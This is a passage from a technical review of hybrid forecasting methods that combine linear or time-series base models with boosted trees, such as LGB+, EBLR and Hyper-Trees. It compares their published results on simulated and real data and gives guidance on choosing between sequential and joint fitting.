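Each round of backfitting multiplies the error by ρ² (0.36 here), so it works quickly unless the inputs are very highly correlated. Backfitting is also a good way to test whether the objection matters for a particular data set. Kanziga and colleagues refitted their credit-scoring models in turn and gained only 0.0006 in AUC, so the order hardly mattered in their data.

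### Reasons to keep the base model fixed

A fixed base model gives a complete forecast by itself, so the forecaster can switch the correction off. This is useful when an input to the trees stops arriving, or when conditions move outside the range of the training data, as they did in 2008. After a joint fit, the base part does not forecast well on its own. In the ice cream shop example, the joint regression gives the correct heat effect of 20 units. If the owner replaces the holiday term with its average, the error is 15 units. The base model fitted alone has an error of 12 units, because its inflated heat effect makes up for part of the missing holiday effect.

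A fixed base model is also easier to audit. An insurer can have its pricing GLM approved once and then refit the correction every month without changing the approved coefficients. In a joint fit, new data change both parts. If a trend coefficient changes, sales growth may have changed, or the fit may only have divided the same growth differently between the base model and the trees.

That ambiguity is especially risky for trends. Suppose a shop's customer numbers rise along with its sales. A joint model can attribute the growth to the trend or to splits on customer numbers, and both versions fit the past about equally well, but only the first will keep growing in the forecast. Letting the base model explain all it can is then an advantage, because the base model is the part that can extrapolate the trend. Joint boosting approaches the slope in small steps and may stop before reaching it.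 The same problem arose in the regression-enhanced random forests, where cross-validation chose the penalty to minimise the hybrid's error and shrank the slope too much.

März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, raise different objections to fitting in sequence. Two-step hybrids usually fit a separate base model to each series, which is a burden to maintain for thousands of series and prevents the base models from learning from one another. They are also less suited to series with no clear trend or seasonality. The first objection applies more to the usual practice than to fitting in sequence, since a forecaster can fit one base model to many series.

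### LGB+, a contest between trees and straight lines

LGB+ extends LightGBM so that linear and tree effects build up together. Goulet Coulombe arrives at it by a chain of small changes to the two-step hybrid. If the linear model comes in at full strength, shrink it, so that the trees have something to work with. Once it is small, add more than one linear step, and mix them in with the trees. LGB+ starts from the average outcome and repeats five steps:

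1. Draw a random subsample of the observations and compute the residuals of the forecast so far.
2. Fit a small tree to those residuals.
3. Take a random subset of the inputs, find the one most correlated with the residuals, and fit a straight line to it.
4. Multiply the tree and the line by the learning rate, and measure the error that each would leave on the observations outside the subsample.
5. Add whichever leaves the lower error, and discard the other.

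The random draws make each run a little different, so the final forecast averages several runs.

The ice cream shop shows how this avoids the problem of order, using only the linear steps and a learning rate of 0.1. At first, holidays explain more of sales than heat does (a difference of 42 units against 38), so the first three steps go to holidays. The remaining difference is then 30.6 for holidays and 31.2 for heat, so the fourth step goes to heat. The two coefficients rise together towards 30 for holidays and 20 for heat. Many small steps give roughly the same result as a Lasso, and stopping early acts as a penalty.

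A simpler variant, LGB<sup>A</sup>+, adds a block of 5 to 20 trees, then one linear step, and repeats, instead of choosing between candidates at each step. That choice can be unreliable in short series. With about 250 quarters of data, few observations are left out at each step to compare the candidates, so the wrong one can be chosen by chance.

The steps can leave forecasts too close to the average, so Goulet Coulombe rescales the main version's forecasts by a factor β, the slope from regressing past outcomes on the model's fitted values. He and his colleagues used the same formula to weight a correction, but computed it on held-out data. A factor computed from fitted values may be too large.

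### Eight simulated processes

Goulet Coulombe first tested both versions on data simulated from eight processes with six inputs, ranging from a linear formula to a fast oscillation. The samples have 250, 500 or 1,000 observations, the noise is set at one of three strengths, and each result is an average over ten simulated data sets. The table gives the out-of-sample R² with 250 observations and noise as strong as the signal, so no method can be expected to score above 0.50.

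| Process | Linear regression | Random forest | LightGBM | LGB+ | LGB<sup>A</sup>+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Product and logarithm | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Half linear, half curved | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Curves plus two linear terms | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sine and logarithm | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
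| Distance from a centre point | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Steps and U-shapes | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Fast oscillation | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Both versions beat LightGBM on all eight processes, and neither did badly on any. Linear regression still won where the true process was linear or nearly linear. Goulet Coulombe writes that LGB+ alone beat linear regression on the half-linear process in small, noisy samples. That holds in the table above, except that the regression was slightly ahead, at 0.25 against 0.24, when the noise was twice as strong as the signal.

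The linear steps cannot explain all of the gain over LightGBM. In the process based on distance from a centre point, a linear regression explains nothing, yet LGB+ raised the R² from 0.28 to 0.34. Subsampling and averaging over several runs probably account for some of this gain, and a forecaster can do both with ordinary boosted trees. The test inputs also cover the same range as the training inputs, so the simulations don't test extrapolation.

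### Six US economic series

The main test forecasts six quarterly US series one, two and four quarters ahead, using several hundred transformed inputs and their lags. The training data start in 1961, and the models are refitted every two years. The table shows the root mean squared error one quarter ahead, divided by that of an autoregression with four past values, so a figure below 1 means a smaller error than the autoregression's. The later period runs from 2021 to early 2025 for inflation, housing starts and the interest rate spread, and from 2022 to early 2025 for the other three series.

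| Series | LightGBM, 2007–19 | LGB+, 2007–19 | LGB<sup>A</sup>+, 2007–19 | LightGBM, after COVID | LGB+, after COVID | LGB<sup>A</sup>+, after COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| GDP | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 1.69 |
| Housing starts | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
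| Inflation | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Interest rate spread | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

LGB+ did best on unemployment before COVID, where it cut the autregression's error by a third. Most of that improvement came from linear steps on past unemployment and new claims for unemployment benefits. Claims precede measured unemployment almost mechanically, and a straight line describes that link more simply than a set of splits. Even so, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 1.86, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The test period has only 51 quarters, and the financial crisis dominates it.

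In Goulet Coulombe's pre-COVID results, the hybrid, LGB+, consistently outperformed plain LightGBM only one quarter ahead. Two quarters ahead, LGB+ was better on three series and worse on three. Four quarters ahead, LightGBM was better on all six. The paper nevertheless concludes that LGB+ consistently outperforms LightGBM before COVID.

After COVID, the pattern reversed. LGB+ had a lower error than LightGBM in 14 of the 18 combinations of series and horizon, but it had a higher error than the plain autoregression in 10 of them. These results are based on 13 to 17 quarters.

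In this period some of the linear effects made the forecasts worse. To measure what an input contributes, Goulet Coulombe shuffles its values and records how much the forecast error rises. For industrial production after 2021, shuffling two of the inputs in the linear part, nondurable materials production and spending on services, reduced the error. Materials output used to drop before recessions, so when it dropped again after the interest rate rises of 2022, the linear part forecast a recession that never came. Building permits, the best predictor of housing starts before COVID, also began to make the forecasts worse. The trees compensated for this in the housing forecasts, using inventories, job vacancies and corporate bond rates to predict the slowdown.

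The decomposition for industrial production comes from LGB<sup>A</sup>+, whose error was 69% above the autoregression's, while LGB+'s error was 3% below it. LGB<sup>A</sup>+'s fixed schedule may partly explain the gap, because it adds linear steps whether or not they help.

A two-step hybrid could have failed in the same way if its base model had included materials production. But if the forecaster commits to using only a few past values of the series itself, the search cannot find such a link. Choosing the form early hurts the forecast when that form is wrong, but gives some protection when old relationships break.

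The largest gap in the evidence is that the paper does not compare LGB+ with the method it is meant to replace, which fits a linear model and then fits trees to its residuals. The competitors are autoregressions, penalised regressions, a random forest, LightGBM, neural networks, a pretrained model for tables called TabPFN, and a survey of professional forecasters. An earlier Goulet Coulombe paper, *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020), did include a sequential benchmark, which filters the series with a two-lag autoregression and then fits a random forest. Without such a benchmark, the LGB+ results show that adding linear terms to boosted trees can help at short horizons, but not that fitting the two together beats fitting them in sequence.

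### Turning the trees' findings into inputs

*Explainable boosted linear regression for time series forecasting* proposes a method, EBLR, that revises the linear model each time the trees find something:

1. Fit a linear model and compute its residuals.
2. Fit one regression tree to the residuals, using all the inputs, and prune it.
3. Find the group in which the average residual is furthest from zero.
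4. Add a yes-or-no input that marks membership of that group, and refit the linear model.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then add the original inputs and refit once more.

In an invented sales series, for example, promotions raise sales more at weekends than on weekdays. EBLR first finds the group "weekend and promotion", and the refitted model gives that rule its own coefficient. Each refit updates every coefficient, so an effect shared by several inputs does not stay credited to the one that entered the model first. The result is a single regression that a person can read line by line.

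The table gives root mean squared errors as a share of average sales or consumption. The store data are daily sales from the Rossmann drugstore chain. The boosted trees and random forest forecast the series directly.

| Data | Linear regression | EBLR | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sales | 0.327 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 100 Rossmann stores | 0.175 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.167 |
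| Istanbul electricity, hourly | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.030 |

EBLR recovered most of what a linear regression misses, and on the store data it came close to boosted trees. Its win over boosted trees on electricity is weaker evidence, because the trees kept one untuned setting throughout, while EBLR's rules were doubled from 50 to 100 for that data set when the model was still improving. A regression with 100 rules is also much harder to read than one with five. EBLR chooses the group with the largest average residual, whatever its size, which favours small groups, whose averages are the noisiest. Pruning and a Lasso penalty on the new inputs limit the risk of fitting noise. As with LGB+, the tests leave out the ordinary two-step hybrid.

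### Trees that set the coefficients

Hyper-Trees, the method that März and Rasul propose, have no residual step at all. The forecast comes from a time series model, and boosted trees choose its coefficients for each period. With one past value, the model is

forecast = θ(x) × previous value

where x stands for inputs such as the weekday or the type of store. The trees are LightGBM's, but the software computes how the forecast error changes with θ instead of with the forecast. Under squared error and without a penalty, the best change to θ in a group of periods is

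sum of (error × previous value) / sum of (previous value)²

which is the slope from regressing the errors on the previous values within that group.

Suppose a bakery sells 30% more on Saturdays than on Fridays, and θ is 1 for every day so far. For the Saturday group the formula gives 0.3, so with a learning rate of 1 the coefficient becomes 1.3. If Friday sales are 250, the Saturday forecast is 325. If Friday sales later grow to 500, the forecast is 650. A residual hybrid that learned a correction of +75 at the lower level would forecast 575 in the second case. Hyper-Trees can therefore forecast beyond the range of past sales even though θ cannot go beyond the values the trees have learned.

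A model that uses 12 or 21 past values needs a coefficient for each, and growing separate trees for every coefficient is slow. In a second version, Hyper-TreeNet, the trees produce a single number per period and a small neural network turns it into all the coefficients.

This study is the only one of the three to include a two-step hybrid with boosted trees. The hybrid subtracts a cubic polynomial trend and a seasonal pattern from each series and fits LightGBM to the rest. The table shows total absolute error as a percentage of the total actual value, for models fitted separately to each monthly series.

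| Data | Exponential smoothing | LightGBM | Two-step hybrid | Hyper-Trees | Hyper-TreeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers (1 series) | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Australian electricity (5) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Australian retail (133) | 6.1 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Tourism (366) | 18.5 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

The two-step hybrid was worse than LightGBM alone on all four data sets. The cubic trend is a likely cause, because a cubic curve can rise or fall sharply as soon as the data end. Exponential smoothing beat both LightGBM and the hybrid on the retail and tourism series, so a hybrid built on it would have been a stronger competitor. The results are better evidence against cubic trends than against fitting in sequence.

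März and Rasul also trained one model on all 1,115 Rossmann stores, with promotions, holidays and store types as inputs. The error was 8.74% for Hyper-Trees and 8.69% for LightGBM with past sales as inputs. They did not include the two-step hybrid in this comparison. Another experiment compared training in stages with training together, and joint training did better by 9.5% to 11.5%. But its two stages were trees and a neural network that takes the trees' groups as input, so the result is only weak evidence about fitting a base model and its correction together.

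Hyper-Trees depend heavily on the choice of time series model, because the trees can adjust the coefficients of the model's formula but not its form. One version built on exponential smoothing assumes that the seasonal pattern grows in proportion to the level. On the tourism series, where the patterns vary, its error was 24.5%, compared with 18.4% for the autoregressive version.

### A menu of components

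*Model-based boosting*, which statisticians developed before LGB+, offers a wider choice at each step. The forecaster writes a formula that lists the allowed components, such as a linear effect of price, a smooth curve for temperature and a small tree for interactions. Each round fits all of them to the current residuals and adds a fraction of the one that fits best. As Goulet Coulombe points out, the software measures the fit on the training sample, which gives flexible components an advantage. A forecaster can reduce this advantage by penalising the flexible components until all have about the same degrees of freedom. LGB+ instead chooses between only two kinds of step, comparing them on left-out observations.

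The Python library gbnet trains a linear trend and boosted trees together. Its forecasting model starts with a least-squares trend line. Each round then updates both the trend and the tree-based parts, which represent the seasonal pattern and changes in the trend. By default, the trend has a learning rate of 0.9 and the seasonal trees 0.17, so the line captures most of any effect that both could fit. This is close to a two-step hybrid, except that the base model can still change while the trees are being fitted.

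### The base forecast as an input

Another way to avoid a fixed commitment is to give the trees the base forecast as one more input, which they can use only where it has been reliable. Malla (2026) tried this on a daily index of wholesale prices in Kathmandu, in *Kalimati Vegetable Price Index Forecasting with a Momentum Corrected Online Stacking Ensemble*. Boosted trees received 64 inputs, including past prices and festival dates, plus the fitted values of an ARIMA model. A residual hybrid in the same study used an LSTM network to correct the ARIMA model. The table gives root mean squared errors in index points.

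| Model | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA alone | 3.06 | 4.12 | 5.24 | 10.11 |
| Boosted trees alone | 3.34 | 2.78 | 2.12 | 1.98 |
| Boosted trees with ARIMA as an input | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.92 | 4.33 |
| LSTM alone | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| ARIMA corrected by an LSTM | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 9.72 |

At 90 days, the extra input more than doubled the trees' error, probably because it was much less accurate in the test than in training. An ARIMA model's fitted values are forecasts one day ahead, so during training the input was almost always close to the actual value. In the test, it consisted of forecasts up to 90 days ahead, which were off by about 10 points, and the trees still relied on it.

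The residual hybrid did far worse because it adds the whole base forecast, whatever its quality. Trees that receive the base forecast as an input can at least partly discount a bad one, but they cannot follow a good trend forecast beyond the range of past values. All the figures seem to come from a single forecast starting on 1 July 2022, so the 7-day errors cover only one week.

*Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a pharmaceutical forecasting design that also feeds a base forecast to trees. Its rule that the trees train on out-of-fold base forecasts, made at the horizon used in practice, would prevent the mismatch. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also plan the right test, which runs the same trees with and without the Prophet input and changes nothing else. They have not run it yet and make no claim about accuracy. Their earlier experiments let a day's own sales leak into one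 of the inputs.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Accuracy against a two-step hybrid | Data needed | Explaining a forecast | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step hybrid | – | Base model and trees can use different histories | Base forecast plus a correction | Base model alone is already a benchmark |
| LGB+ | Not tested | Worked with about 250 quarters | Linear part plus tree part | Refit as a whole, averaged over several runs |
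| EBLR | Not tested | Enough cases behind every rule | One regression with added rules | Search for rules again at each origin |
| Hyper-Trees | Better on four data sets, against a weak hybrid | Inputs that describe each series well | Coefficients that change by period | Refit as a whole |
| Base forecast as an input | Better at 14 to 90 days on one series, with an LSTM in the hybrid | Past base forecasts at the right horizon | Trees only | Run with and without the input |

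The two models of a two-step hybrid can use data of different lengths, whereas LGB+ and Hyper-Trees train everything on the same rows. If promotion records exist for only two of ten years, a forecaster using a joint method must drop eight years of data or fill in the missing records.

An LGB+ forecast can be explained as the exact sum of a linear part and a tree part, but the linear part is built up over many small steps, and the trees may also capture some linear effects. With the alternating version of LGB+, a forecast can also be explained as a weighted average of past outcomes. For the unemployment forecast of June 2009, the heaviest weights fell on the four quarters just before it and on 1974–75, when unemployment had also risen fast. EBLR forecasts are the easiest to explain, as long as there are few rules.

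Joint methods make one part of validation easier because, like ordinary boosting, they don't need out-of-fold residuals. But they provide no separate base forecast, so the forecaster has to fit a base model separately to find out what the trees added. Faults are also harder to trace than in a two-step hybrid, where the stored base forecasts and corrections show which model was wrong.

Backfitting is the easiest way to decide. The forecaster builds the two-step hybrid, gives the trees the base model's inputs, and refits the two models in turn two or three times at each test origin. If the held-out error hardly changes, as in the credit study, keeping the base model fixed loses almost no accuracy and makes the hybrid easier to explain. If the error falls clearly, the base model is absorbing effects of the trees' inputs. It is then worth moving those inputs into the base model or trying a joint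 method on the same origins.
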